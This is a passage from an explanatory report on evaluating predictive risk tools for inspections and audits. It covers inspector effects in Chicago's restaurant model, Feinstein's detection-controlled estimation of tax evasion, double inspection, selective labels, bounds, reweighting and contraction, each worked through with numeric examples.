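Published accounts differ on whether the inspector variable refers to the previous inspection or the current one. Kannan and colleagues describe it as the group of the inspector who last visited the restaurant. They object that a restaurant has no control over who inspects it and should not get a higher risk score for having had a strict inspector. Singh and colleagues describe it as the group of the inspector who carries out the inspection whose result the model predicts.

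The city's documents suggest that the model used the current inspector as a predictor, though none states this outright. The city's project page lists "Inspector assigned" among the predictors, and slides from the City of Chicago (2019) list "Sanitarian Assigned". According to the City of Chicago's *Food Inspections Evaluation*, which describes the published code, analysts joined the datasets using identifiers that included the inspection's own number, which would normally match an inspector to the inspection they carried out.

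The size of the gap between groups also suggests that the variable describes the current inspector. Inspectors from different groups visited most restaurants, so if the variable described the previous inspector, each group's figures would mix the results of many current inspectors. A range as wide as 2.4% to 40.6% would then be hard to explain.

The live system may have worked differently from the published test. PBS reported that the city's director of food protection used the scores to assign inspectors to restaurants. A score that depends on the assigned inspector cannot be final before the assignment, so the department may have filled in the inspector variable some other way, perhaps with the previous inspector. This is a guess, but it would reconcile the two accounts.

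The model estimates what a particular inspector will record if it uses the current inspector as a predictor. If it uses the previous inspector, a restaurant's score depends partly on how strict that inspector was. In both cases the score is a worse guide to the offence rate than it appears.

Kannan and colleagues recommend dropping the variable, but this would not entirely remove the inspectors' influence. When Singh and colleagues retrained the model without it, the purple group's inspections still came earlier than average. Other predictors were correlated with the inspector's group. Past violations are probably one of them, since a strict inspector may have recorded them.

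The researchers had more success when they kept the model but used it only to reorder each group's own inspections. The groups then found violations at about the same time on average, and differences between parts of the city shrank. Under the original model's schedule, two of the city's nine regions had waited at least ten days longer than average for inspectors to find critical violations. An evaluator can similarly compare high-scoring and low-scoring cases that the same officer checked.

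### Hit rates that rose after the launch

Many agencies would evaluate a tool by comparing hit rates before and after its introduction. Kannan and colleagues made this comparison for Chicago, using 50,462 routine inspections and 17,088 inspections prompted by complaints, from January 2010 to June 2018. After 2015, the hit rates of routine inspections rose for five of the 14 types of critical violation and fell for one.

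Kannan and colleagues reasoned that if the model helped inspectors catch problems earlier, complaint inspections should find the same number of violations or fewer. Instead, hit rates for complaint inspections also rose. The model schedules only routine inspections, so something else had probably changed. The researchers suggested that different restaurants had opened and closed, or that better training had made inspectors stricter. Department staff who saw the results said that changes made after feedback from the state health department could explain the increase.

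An increase in officers' skill or strictness can easily be mistaken for the effect of a successful tool. If offences are present in 30% of cases and training raises the detection rate from 50% to 60%, the hit rate rises from 15% to 18%, even if the agency selects cases exactly as before. In Chicago, there was little reason to expect the model to raise the overall hit rate, because inspectors visited the same establishments in a different order. Inspectors did not see the scores, but Kannan and colleagues note that inspectors might have guessed that an early visit meant high risk and become stricter.

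The starting date is also uncertain. Kannan and colleagues say that the department began using the model in January 2015, while the City of Chicago's *Mayor Emanuel Announces New Innovative System to Prioritize Food Safety Health Inspections* (2015) announced its launch on 30 July. If the department was not yet using the model in the first half of the year, a comparison that splits the data in January wrongly counts those months as part of the period when it was in use.

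### Inspectors who are new to a restaurant

The same inspector may also record different results depending on whether they have been to a place before. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2014) analysed 426,831 regular restaurant inspections in Florida by 358 inspectors. Inspectors new to a restaurant recorded 9.4 violations on average, almost two more than those who had been there before.

The gap narrowed when Jin and Lee accounted for lasting differences between restaurants and between inspectors. Inspectors new to a restaurant still reported 17.5% more critical violations than inspectors on their second visit, 14.6% more of the violations that Florida classed as risk factors, and 12.7% more non-critical violations.

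Jin and Lee attribute this to fresh eyes. The effect was larger when the previous inspector had visited the restaurant many times, which they see as a sign that inspectors slacken over repeated visits. Inspectors who had done 30 or fewer inspections recorded 18% to 27% more violations, and inspectors tended to record fewer as the day went on.

Inspectors also differed in the kinds of violation they recorded. Their tendency to report critical violations correlated at 0.73 with their tendency to report risk factors, but at only 0.44 with their tendency to report non-critical violations. A single strictness rating for each officer would hide these differences.

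The restaurants may also have reacted to their inspectors, by cleaning more thoroughly for a strict one. Jin and Lee could observe only the product of the number of violations and the inspector's chance of reporting them, so they looked at visits by inspectors the restaurant had not expected. A restaurant has to clean its kitchen before it knows who will arrive. If it has prepared for a strict inspector and a lenient one comes, that inspector should find even fewer violations than usual. Jin and Lee found a small effect of this kind for critical violations. An inspector much more lenient than the last one found about 2% fewer than if the restaurant had expected that inspector.

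Florida did not assign its inspectors at random. Most worked in a territory near home, and 80% to 90% of an inspector's visits in a year were in four zip codes. But new inspectors often arrived because others had retired or the agency had hired staff, which individual restaurants could not influence. Jin and Lee got broadly similar results when they used only the variation in new arrivals that came from local retirement and hiring.

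These results suggest that a risk tool with no ability to rank cases could seem to find around 15% more violations per visit if an agency sends flagged cases to officers who have never seen them and leaves the controls with their usual officers.

### What random assignment can identify

Random assignment removes the problem that some officers get worse cases. Suppose an agency divides its flagged cases at random between officers A and B, who record an offence in 24% and 12% of them. With enough cases, the offence rate p is practically the same for both officers. If neither records false findings, then

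p·d(A) = 0.24 and p·d(B) = 0.12

Dividing one equation by the other cancels p and shows that A detects twice as large a share of offences as B, but not what either share is. The hit rates fit an offence rate of 30% with detection rates of 80% for A and 40% for B just as well as an offence rate of 40% with detection rates of 60% and 30%.

More cases would make the ratio more precise but would not show which of these explanations is right. With 100 cases each, the 12-point difference between A and B has a margin of error of about 10 points, and with 400 each it is about 5.

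The ratio is often sufficient to correct a lift. Suppose the true offence rates are again 30% among flagged cases and 10% among controls, and that A detects 80% of offences and B detects 40%. A checks 800 flagged cases and 200 controls, while B checks 200 flagged cases and 800 controls. Together they record offences in 21.6% of flagged cases and 4.8% of controls, which gives a lift of 4.5. But A's hit rates are 24% for flagged cases and 8% for controls, and B's are 12% and 4%, so the lift is 3 for each officer, which is correct.

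This within-officer comparison works because each officer's detection rate cancels out. It requires the flagged cases to be similar across officers, and the controls to be similar too. It also requires each officer to search flagged cases and controls equally hard, which random assignment does not guarantee if officers know which cases the tool flagged.

False findings are a harder problem. Suppose offences are present in 20% of cases and officers A and B both detect 60% of them. B never records a false finding, while A records an offence in 15% of compliant cases. B's hit rate is 12%, and A's is 12% plus 80% × 15%, or 24%. These are the same hit rates as before, but here A is no better than B at finding offences. With random assignment, we can attribute the difference to the officers rather than the cases, but we can't tell whether the officer with more findings is more skilled or just stricter.

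### Detection-controlled estimation

Some researchers have used a statistical model to try to estimate the level of detection from ordinary inspection records. *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (Feinstein, 1991) applied this approach, called detection-controlled estimation, to the IRS's Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program, which audited a random sample of returns with extra cases from groups prone to evasion. The study used 2,267 returns from 1982 and 3,050 from 1985. Examiners had found understated income in about two-thirds of these returns, when weighted to represent all taxpayers.

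The share of audits with a finding ranged from 25% to above 90% among examiners with at least 15 cases. Feinstein modelled how much each taxpayer evaded and what fraction of that the examiner found. He did not want to treat the shares as measures of skill, because some examiners had more honest taxpayers than others and an examiner who found something may have missed some evasion.

The evasion equation describes the taxpayer:

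Y₁* = X₁β₁ + ε₁

X₁ contains characteristics of the taxpayer, such as income, tax rate, marital status and whether they run a business or a farm. The coefficients β₁ measure how each characteristic is related to evasion, and ε₁ is a random term for factors not in the data. If Y₁* is positive, it is the amount of income the taxpayer concealed; otherwise there was no evasion.

The detection equation describes the examiner:

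Y₂* = X₂β₂ + ε₂

The examiner finds all the evasion if Y₂* is 1 or more, and none if it is 0 or less. Between 0 and 1, Y₂* is the fraction of evasion found. X₂ contains the examiner's grade and the number of extra forms on the return, a rough measure of complexity. It also contains a separate effect for each examiner with at least 15 audits in the sample, of whom there were 43 in each year.

In the basic model, the two random terms are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. Feinstein also assumed that examiners never report evasion that did not happen, which he says agrees with IRS "folklore".

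The next step is to calculate how likely each audit result would be for given values of the coefficients. An audit without a finding can come about in two ways: the taxpayer was honest, or the taxpayer evaded and the examiner missed it. If P(E) is the probability of evasion and P(D) is the probability that the examiner finds at least some of it, then

P(no finding) = [1 − P(E)] + P(E)·[1 − P(D)] = 1 − P(E)·P(D)

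In the model, P(E) = Φ(X₁β₁/σ₁) and P(D) = Φ(X₂β₂/σ₂), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

An audit that finds an amount Y is more complicated. A finding of $1,000 could be all of a $1,000 evasion, half of a $2,000 evasion or a tenth of a $10,000 one. The likelihood adds these possibilities together:

L(Y) = f(Y)·P(all found) + ∫ f(y)·g(Y | y) dy, for all y greater than Y

The function f(y) is the probability density of evading an amount y, and g(Y | y) is the density of finding Y when the true amount is y. Feinstein then used a computer to search for the coefficients that make the whole set of audit results most likely.

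The method estimates a lower examiner effect for an examiner who finds less evasion than colleagues do on similar returns. If many examiners find a lot of evasion in one type of taxpayer's returns, it predicts more evasion for that type. It therefore adjusts each examiner's estimate for their caseload, and the estimate for each type of taxpayer for the examiners who checked the returns. It can adjust only for characteristics in the data, so random assignment would still help.

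### What Feinstein found

The average examiner detected about 50% of evaded income in both years. Feinstein strongly rejected the hypothesis that detection was complete and equal across returns. He concluded that differences between examiners explained at least as much of the variation in detected evasion as differences between taxpayers.

Feinstein estimated total evasion by multiplying detected evasion by one divided by the average detection rate. His preferred multipliers were 1.94 for 1982 and 1.96 for 1985, so audits that found $1 billion would imply a total of just under $2 billion. Using these multipliers, he estimated a total tax gap of $63.4 billion for 1982 and $83.7 billion for 1987. The IRS, using a different method, estimated $62.6 billion and $84.9 billion. He thought this agreement substantially improved confidence in both sets of estimates.

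The multipliers may be less precise than Feinstein's text suggests. It gives margins of ±0.42 and ±0.49 as 90% confidence intervals, but his table labels the same numbers as standard errors. If the table is right, the 90% interval for 1982 runs from about 1.25 to 2.6, so examiners might have detected anywhere from 38% to 80% of evaded income.

Some of the detailed results are also puzzling. For an average return in 1982, junior examiners detected 50% of evasion and senior examiners 37%. In 1985, juniors detected 34% and seniors 52%. Feinstein suggests that senior examiners improved relative to juniors, but such a large reversal in three years could also mean that the estimates are unstable. In another version of the model, examiners seemed slightly worse at detecting overstated deductions than unreported income. Tax officials generally believe the opposite, because deductions leave a paper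 trail, and Feinstein calls the result "somewhat troubling".

When he assumed instead that examiners catch every overstated deduction, the multiplier for 1985 rose from 1.96 to 2.77, and the implied detection rate fell from 51% to 36%.

Feinstein's main caution is about identification, meaning whether the data can determine a quantity at all. In a simplified example, the probability of evasion is an average level p₀ multiplied by a factor for the taxpayer, and the probability of detection is an average level q₀ multiplied by a factor for the examiner. The data contain only evasion that an examiner detected, so we can estimate only the product p₀q₀. Frequent evasion with poor detection would produce the same data as rare evasion with good detection, which is also the problem with A's and B's hit rates.

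Feinstein notes that this mathematical form is the only one in which the absolute levels formally cannot be separated. With normal distributions, the model does estimate detection separately. But that estimate depends on the assumed shape of the distributions, and he acknowledges that his evasion equation fits the data poorly, probably because a few people evade very large amounts.

In effect, the model finds the best examiners in the data, gives them the highest detection rates and measures everyone else against them. The estimated detection rate of these "best" examiners varied from about 75% to over 90% between versions of the model. Feinstein suggests that if the IRS could identify outstanding examiners independently and give them a set of reference cases, it could use their results to set the level of everyone else's estimated detection rates.

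The method is particularly hard to use for evaluating a risk tool when officers can see its flags. A flag may be associated with more offences, so it belongs in the evasion equation, but it may also make officers search harder, so it belongs in the detection equation too. Feinstein had this difficulty with the number of forms on a return. Examiners seemed to detect a larger share of evasion on complicated returns, but he could not test whether this was because they tried harder or because there was more evasion to find.

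He also estimated a version for 1982 that allowed the random parts of evasion and detection to be correlated, and found a correlation of 0.8. One possible reason is that examiners search a return harder when they notice warning signs that are missing from the data. Allowing for the correlation narrowed the range of examiners' detection rates to between 40% and 70%. Some of the apparent differences in skill may therefore have been a response to suspicious returns.

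### Using two inspections to find the level

Inspecting the same cases a second time can supply the missing level without assuming the shape of any distribution. Suppose officers A and B separately check the same 1,000 cases, and neither records false findings. A finds 240 offences, B finds 120, and 96 offences appear on both lists.

B's list works as a test of A. Of the 120 offences that B found, A also found 96, so A's detection rate is 96/120, or 80%. Likewise, B found 96 of A's 240, so B's detection rate is 40%. If A's 240 findings are 80% of the total, the cases contain 300 offences. In general,

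total offences = (A's findings × B's findings) / findings in common

which here is 240 × 120 / 96 = 300. The two officers found 264 different offences between them, so the estimate implies that both of them missed another 36. Ecologists use the same calculation, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations.

The overlap distinguishes between the explanations that produce the same hit rates. With 300 offences and detection rates of 80% and 40%, the expected overlap is 300 × 0.80 × 0.40 = 96. With 400 offences and detection rates of 60% and 30%, it would be 400 × 0.60 × 0.30 = 72.

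The estimate of 300 has a margin of error of about 20 either way from chance alone. An agency could save money by giving a second inspection to a random 200 of the 1,000 cases. The expected estimate for that subset would be about 60 offences, give or take 9. To correct a lift, the agency would need to do this separately for flagged cases and controls.

The calculation is correct only if the inspections are independent, meaning that B is equally likely to find an offence whether or not A found it. This assumption can fail for several reasons.

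Suppose B reads A's notes and, as a result, records 30 more of the offences that A found. B's total rises to 150 and the overlap to 126, so the estimate falls to 240 × 150 / 126, or about 286. This lower estimate makes the officers look better at finding offences than they are. The second officer should therefore not know what the first one found.

The first inspection might change the case. If a restaurant fixes 60 of A's 240 findings before B arrives, B finds 40% of the remaining 180, which is 72, and 24 of the 60 that A missed, for a total of 96. The estimate becomes 240 × 96 / 72 = 320. Even without a first inspection, conditions in a kitchen change from day to day. Kannan and colleagues found that two kinds of temperature-related violation seemed more frequent in summer, so officers visiting months apart would not be inspecting the same conditions. Tax audits have an advantage because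 last year's income does not change, although the taxpayer may start to hide documents after the first audit.

The officers might have different specialities. If A concentrates on deductions and B on income, each will miss much of what the other finds, so the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.

False findings can distort the estimate more than any of these. Suppose each officer also records an offence in 5% of the 700 compliant cases, and their mistakes are unrelated. A's total rises to 275 and B's to 155, but the overlap grows only from 96 to about 98, so the estimate rises from 300 to around 436. An agency should therefore resolve the cases on which officers disagree before calculating the estimate, for example by having a panel examine the evidence. However, if both officers misunderstand a rule in the same way, their mistakes will look like confirmed offences.

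### Evasion that random audits miss

The most serious threat to independence is probably that some offences are harder to find than others. An offence that A missed is more likely to be hard to find, so B will probably miss it too. The overlap will then be too large and the estimate too low.

In the extreme case, some offences are so well hidden that neither officer could find them. Suppose this is true of 100 out of 400 offences, and that A detects 80% of the other 300 while B detects 40%. A will find 240 and B will find 120, with 96 in common, so the formula will again give a total of 300. The true detection rates are 60% and 30%, but nothing in the results indicates that the hidden offences exist, and adding a third officer with the same methods would not help.

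Feinstein describes direct evidence, from a 1976 IRS study, that random tax audits miss a lot of evasion. After examiners in the random audit programme had carried out their standard audits, other examiners went over certain returns again, using information records about the taxpayers that the programme's examiners did not normally have. They found considerable evasion that the first audits had missed, particularly in some categories of income and deductions.

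The IRS combined this study with research on specific items, such as tips, to calculate a multiplier for each line of the tax return. The multipliers ranged from 1.0, where audits found everything, to 3.28, where they found only about 30%. Selecting returns at random makes the sample representative, but it doesn't help auditors find more in each return.

Unlike a design that sends two equally equipped officers, the 1976 design gave the second examiners better information. The agency could use their results as a standard for judging the first audits, so the two did not need to be independent. But the accuracy of that standard depends on what the extra information reveals. Records from employers and banks can expose wages or interest that a taxpayer left out, but they are less likely to expose income that moves through several tiers of partnerships, which TIGTA reported the IRS struggles to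 trace even in dedicated audits. The multipliers may therefore still be too low for sophisticated evasion.

Offences that officers cannot detect can make a good risk tool look mediocre. Suppose there are 300 offences in 1,000 flagged cases and 100 in 1,000 controls, but officers cannot detect half of those in the flagged cases and a tenth of those in the controls. Even a perfect double inspection would produce estimates of 150 and 90 offences, a lift of 1.7 instead of 3. The better the tool is at picking out well-hidden evasion, the more this method will understate its lift. To correct that, the agency needs evidence from outside the audit, such as foreign bank records or a whistleblower's information.

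## Testing a tool on past cases that officers chose to inspect

The cheapest way to test a risk tool is to run it on past cases. The evaluator scores each case using only the information available at the time, then compares the scores with what officers recorded. Chicago tested its restaurant model this way, with the advantage that its inspectors visit every establishment. Tax authorities, benefit agencies and police forces check only some of their cases, so their records contain no result for the rest.

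This is the selective labels problem, which Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues set out formally in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2020) gives a simple example from policing, in which researchers may learn whether a pedestrian is carrying contraband only if an officer searches them. The missing results would do little harm if officers chose cases at random, but they choose cases they find suspicious, often for reasons that nobody entered in the database, such as a tip-off or a manager who seemed nervous.

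### How officers' choices distort the test

Suppose a tool gives high scores to 1,000 businesses and low scores to another 1,000. Of the high scorers, 30% are committing offences, compared with 10% of the low scorers, so the tool ranks businesses well. In the past, officers inspected all the high scorers, because their history of violations looked bad, but inspected a low scorer only after a tip-off. They received tip-offs about 60 of the 100 low-scoring offenders and 60 of the 900 compliant low scorers.

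If officers detect every offence in the businesses they inspect, their hit rate is 30% among high scorers and 50% (60 out of 120) among low scorers. These rates make the tool appear to rank businesses backwards, although the offence rate is only 4.5% among the 880 low scorers that nobody inspected.

Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when doctors assess a screening test using only the patients they selected for a definitive test. Suppose 100 patients have a disease and the screening test catches 60 of them. Doctors then biopsy everyone who tested positive and a tenth of those who tested negative, which confirms the disease in 60 of the first group and 4 of the second. The screening test appears to catch 94% of cases (60 out of 64), but it catches only 60%. An agency that inspects all its flagged cases and a tenth of the others would overstate the share of offences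 its tool catches by just as much.

Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found a case where a model's ranking seems to have reversed. They studied models that use an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to predict acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart. Doctors need catheterisation, an invasive procedure, to confirm which patients have a blockage that needs treatment. In one hospital's emergency department records, doctors catheterised patients after 2,437 visits and performed neither catheterisation nor a stress test after 65,854.

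The researchers trained three models on the catheterised patients to predict who would get a stent or a bypass. They measured each model's ranking by its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random patient with the outcome than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The models' AUC was 0.74 to 0.77 among catheterised patients. Among untested patients, their AUC for predicting a major cardiac event within 30 days was 0.38 to 0.48, so patients with higher scores tended to be at lower risk.

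Schubert and colleagues attribute this to forms of the disease that may not show up on an ECG. Doctors who catheterise a patient with a normal ECG usually have another reason, such as worrying symptoms, and many of these patients turn out to be ill. A model trained only on catheterised patients can therefore learn to treat a normal ECG as a warning sign. But a normal ECG is reassuring among patients who were not catheterised, as most of them had no such symptoms.

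The models had not learned to predict cardiac events, so the change of outcome could explain part of the drop. But another model, trained on a kind of heart attack that tends to show up on an ECG, achieved an AUC of 0.71 for the same events in the same untested patients, so the ECGs did contain useful information about risk. In the researchers' simulations, the ranking reversed only when doctors tested selectively and some of the disease was not visible in the model's inputs. Both conditions are probably common in inspection. If auditors examine ordinary-looking tax returns only after a tip-off, a tool trained on their audits may learn that ordinary-looking returns are suspicious.

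Some evaluators leave uninspected cases out of the test, while others count them as compliant. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) describes the second practice in medicine, where many models count patients without a test result as healthy.

How an evaluator treats uninspected businesses can change which group looks riskier. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 businesses, 200 of them (20%) with offences, and officers detect every offence in the businesses they inspect. In the north, they inspect 500 businesses on slight suspicion and find offences in 130. In the south, they inspect 100 on strong suspicion and find offences in 50. If the evaluator leaves out the uninspected businesses, the offence rate seems to be 26% in the north and 50% in the south. If the evaluator counts them as compliant, it seems to be 13% in the north and 5% in the south.

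### Worst-case bounds

An evaluator can calculate the lowest and highest hit rates a tool could have had without assuming anything about how officers chose their cases. Suppose a tool flags 1,000 cases, and officers inspect 600 of them and record 120 findings, a hit rate of 20%. The hit rate for all flagged cases would have been 12% (120/1,000) if inspecting the other 400 would have produced no findings, and 52% (520/1,000) if every one of them would have produced a finding.

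In general, if officers inspect a share s of the flagged cases and have a hit rate of h in those, then

s·h ≤ hit rate had they inspected every flagged case ≤ s·h + (1 − s)

The width of this range is 1 − s, the share of cases that officers left uninspected. A larger dataset does not narrow the range. With a million flagged cases and the same proportions, it would still be 12% to 52%.

These bounds are on the hit rate, which leaves out offences that officers miss. If officers detect 60% of offences and record no false findings, the 120 findings imply 200 offences in the inspected cases. The offence rate among all 1,000 flagged cases is then between 20% and 60%.

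Bounds are much less useful for comparing flagged cases with the rest, because officers tend to inspect few unflagged cases. If they inspect 100 out of 1,000 unflagged cases and record 5 findings, the hit rate for all 1,000 is between 0.5% and 90.5%. The hit rate for flagged cases could then be anywhere from about an eighth of the rate for unflagged cases to 104 times that rate.

The evaluator can narrow the range by assuming that officers who choose by suspicion find offences at least as often as they would by choosing at random, which is probably true. The uninspected flagged cases would then have had a hit rate of 20% or less, and the hit rate for all flagged cases would be between 12% and 20%. One rough check on this assumption is to compare officers with similar caseloads. If they inspect the most suspicious cases first, those who inspect a larger share should have lower hit rates, unless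 they are also better at finding offences.

The evaluator can also calculate what hit rate among the uninspected cases would change the conclusion. Suppose the agency's old selection method had a hit rate of 15%. The new tool beats it if inspecting the remaining 400 cases would have produced more than 30 findings, a hit rate of 7.5%. People who know the work may be able to judge whether that is plausible, even if they could not estimate the rate itself. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) addresses the same problem, in which unrecorded factors affect both who is selected and the outcome, and warns that ignoring them leads to misleading evaluations.

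### Comparing two tools on the same missing results

We can sometimes be certain that one tool beats another even if their bounds overlap. Suppose a second tool also flags 1,000 cases, including 800 that the first tool flagged.

| | Both tools flag | Only tool 1 flags | Only tool 2 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 800 | 200 | 200 |
| Inspected | 450 | 150 | 180 |
| Findings | 105 | 15 | 70 |
| Not inspected | 350 | 50 | 20 |

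Tool 2 would produce at least 5 more findings than tool 1, even though the ranges for their hit rates overlap (12% to 52% for tool 1 and 17.5% to 54.5% for tool 2). The 800 shared cases add the same number of findings to both tools, whatever that number is, so the difference depends only on the other cases. In those, tool 1 would produce 15 to 65 findings and tool 2 would produce 70 to 90.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, use this principle to compare an algorithm with every alternative an agency could build from the same data. They judge each algorithm by its error rate in each of two groups of people and how unfairly it treats one group relative to the other. An algorithm is on the "fairness-accuracy frontier" if no alternative is better on one of these three measures and at least as good on the other two.

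When outcomes are missing, an evaluator cannot calculate the frontier exactly. Liu, Molinari and Velez provide a way to check whether any possible set of missing outcomes would put the current algorithm on it. If none would, they can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. This result holds however officers chose their cases, but only if the evaluator measures fairness by the difference between the shares of each group that the algorithm selects, which can be calculated without knowing any outcomes.

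This could help an agency facing a complaint that its tool flags too many people from one group, since the legal question is often whether an equally accurate and less discriminatory alternative exists. But the paper is a preliminary draft from October 2026, and the software and practical applications are still in development. It also assumes that the algorithm's output is the only input to the decision and that every recorded outcome is correct. Neither assumption holds for an agency whose officers choose among flagged cases and miss some offences.

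### Reweighting the inspected cases

An evaluator can get a single estimate instead of a range by also assuming that inspected and uninspected cases with the same recorded characteristics would have had the same hit rate. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". The name is confusing, because officers can choose cases deliberately as long as they rely only on recorded information.

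Suppose the 1,000 flagged cases consist of 500 businesses with a past violation and 500 without one.

| Flagged businesses | Total | Inspected | Findings | Hit rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past violation | 500 | 450 | 108 | 24% | 1.11 |
| No past violation | 500 | 150 | 12 | 8% | 3.33 |

Officers inspected 90% of the first group and 30% of the second, so the second group is underrepresented in the results. To correct this, the evaluator gives each inspected case a weight of one divided by its chance of inspection. The 108 findings in the first group then count as 120 and the 12 in the second count as 40, which makes 160 findings in 1,000 cases. The estimated hit rate for all cases is 16%, compared with 20% in the inspected cases.

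With hundreds of recorded characteristics, the evaluator would train a model to predict each case's chance of inspection and calculate the weights from those predictions. Liu, Molinari and Velez use similar weights in a second part of their paper. They can then estimate the frontier itself, calculate its margin of error and test whether a less discriminatory alternative exists, provided that outcomes are missing at random.

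The estimate of 16% will be wrong if officers relied on something that is not in the data. Suppose they could tell from the street which businesses were well run, and only 2% of the 400 they skipped would have produced a finding. The hit rate for all flagged cases would then be 12.8%, but the agency's records would be the same. In Schubert and colleagues' simulations, weights based only on the model's inputs did not prevent the ranking from reversing. Weights based on the true chance of testing, which took account of the doctors' extra information, restored a useful ranking, but an evaluator would rarely have that information.

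An evaluator cannot tell from past records alone whether they contain everything officers relied on. The evaluator can ask officers why they chose certain cases and look for reasons that have no field in the database. Future evaluations will be easier if officers have to record whether a tip-off or a complaint prompted the visit. The evaluator can also leave out a characteristic that clearly matters and see how much the estimate changes. In the example, leaving out past violations moves the estimate from 16% to 20%. If tip-offs mattered about as much and nobody recorded them, the estimate could be wrong by several percentage points.

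Reweighting also fails if officers never inspect some kinds of case, because there are no inspected cases of those kinds to give more weight to. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that this is common under selective labels, since experts never check the cases they find easiest to dismiss. In their example from New Hampshire, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail, so the courts cannot learn how such defendants behave after release, however much data they collect.

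Very low chances of inspection are almost as bad. If officers inspect 2 out of 100 businesses of some type, each inspection stands for 50 businesses, so one more or one fewer finding changes the estimated total by 50. Chang and Wiens point out that such extreme chances are likely when people test by a strict rule, such as ordering a test only if the patient has certain symptoms. An evaluator can check for this problem by tabulating the share of cases officers inspected in each category. The evaluator can then reweight the categories with plenty of inspections and use worst-case bounds for the others.

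Chang and Wiens propose a different way to train a model with untested cases. Their method first trains a model on tested patients and uses it to estimate each untested patient's probability of being ill, rather than assuming they are healthy. It then retrains the model on both groups, accounting for each patient's chance of being tested, and repeats these steps until the estimates settle. The method does not need weights, but it still assumes that the recorded characteristics are enough to predict illness. They acknowledge that it can't learn from patients who had no chance of being tested.

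### Contraction

Contraction uses differences between decision-makers, which can deal with some unrecorded information. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues introduced the method and tested it on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), the same five researchers studied whether an algorithm could improve on judges' bail decisions. Researchers can see whether a defendant commits a crime on release only if a judge releases them.

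With invented numbers for missed court dates, the method works like this:

1. Find a lenient judge. Suppose this judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants, and 15 of the 90 miss their court date.
2. Use the algorithm to pick the 10 riskiest of the 90 and remove them from the released group. Suppose 6 of them missed court.
3. Count the failures among the remaining 80 defendants. There are 9.
4. Compare this with a stricter judge who released 80 out of 100 similar defendants, 12 of whom missed court.

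At the same release rate, the algorithm's choices lead to 9 missed court dates, compared with 12 for the stricter judge's choices. Every defendant in the comparison was released before trial, so the evaluator does not have to guess what detained defendants would have done.

Contraction requires the two judges to have similar defendants. This is plausible if the court assigns cases by rota, and the evaluator can check whether the judges' defendants have similar recorded characteristics and average risk scores. If one judge sits at weekends and sees different defendants, the comparison is unreliable.

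The result also reflects the lenient judge's decisions. Before the algorithm removed anyone from the released group, the judge had already detained 10 defendants, possibly for good reasons that are not in the data. The method therefore compares a lenient judge followed by an algorithm with a stricter judge. The more defendants the lenient judge releases, the less this matters.

### Why contraction can fail in inspection

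In inspection, officers learn the outcome of the cases they inspect, so the most active officer takes the place of the lenient judge. Suppose officer A inspects 60 of 100 cases. The evaluator keeps the 40 inspected cases that the tool scored highest, which contain 15 findings. Officer B inspects 40 of 100 similar cases and makes 11 findings. The tool's selection seems to produce 36% more findings than B's judgement for the same number of inspections.

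But if A detects 75% of offences and B detects 55%, and neither records false findings, the number of offences in each set of cases is the number of findings divided by the detection rate.

| | Tool's choice from A's cases | B's own choice |
|---|---|---|
| Cases inspected | 40 | 40 |
| Findings | 15 | 11 |
| Detection rate | 75% | 55% |
| Offences present | 20 | 20 |

The tool chose cases no better than B did, and all of its apparent advantage came from A's skill at finding offences. If B detected only 44% of offences, B's 40 cases would have contained 25 offences, and the tool would have chosen worse than B even though its cases produced more findings.

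This problem does not arise in bail, because judges do not produce the record of missed court dates, whereas officers produce the findings from their own inspections. Randomly assigning cases to A and B would not solve the problem, because it would make the cases similar without making the officers similar.

The commentary *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* describes the assumption behind related work by Ben-Michael and colleagues. Under this assumption, each person's outcome can depend on the decision about them, but not on how it was made or on decisions about other people. In their lending example, whether a borrower repays should not depend on whether a loan officer or an algorithm approved the loan.

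Inspection can violate both parts of the assumption. Officers may search harder in cases the tool selects than in cases they choose themselves. Time spent on one case also leaves less for the others. If A had inspected only the 40 highest-scoring cases instead of 60, A would have had 50% more time for each and might have made more than 15 findings.

An evaluator can correct for the difference in skill if the agency has some cases that officers must always inspect and assigns them at random. Suppose A records an offence in 30% of these mandatory inspections and B in 22%. If neither records false findings, B detects 22 offences for every 30 that A would detect in similar cases. B would have made 15 × 22/30 = 11 findings in the tool's 40 cases, the same number as in B's own selection. This assumes that the gap in skill is the same in mandatory and other inspections. If it isn't, the agency has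 to estimate detection rates separately, for example with second inspections.

An evaluator may also be able to compare an officer with themselves. If A inspects 60% of cases in quiet months and 40% in busy ones, the evaluator can apply contraction to the quiet months and compare the result with A's choices in the busy months. A's skill probably doesn't change much from month to month, but A may search less thoroughly when busy, which would favour the tool.

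Even if the officers were equally skilled, this test would be a poor measure of the tool's own selection. A may have inspected only 28 of the 40 cases that the tool scored highest out of all 100. If A recorded 12 findings in those 28, the tool's top 40 would have produced between 12 and 24 findings, depending on the 12 cases that A did not inspect. The test replaces those 12 with cases from lower in the tool's ranking, which A's judgement helped to select.

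The samples are also too small. The difference between 15 and 11 findings in 40 cases each is 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Ten times as many cases would reduce the margin to about 6 points. To get that many, an evaluator would have to combine cases from many officers, whose skills would differ too.

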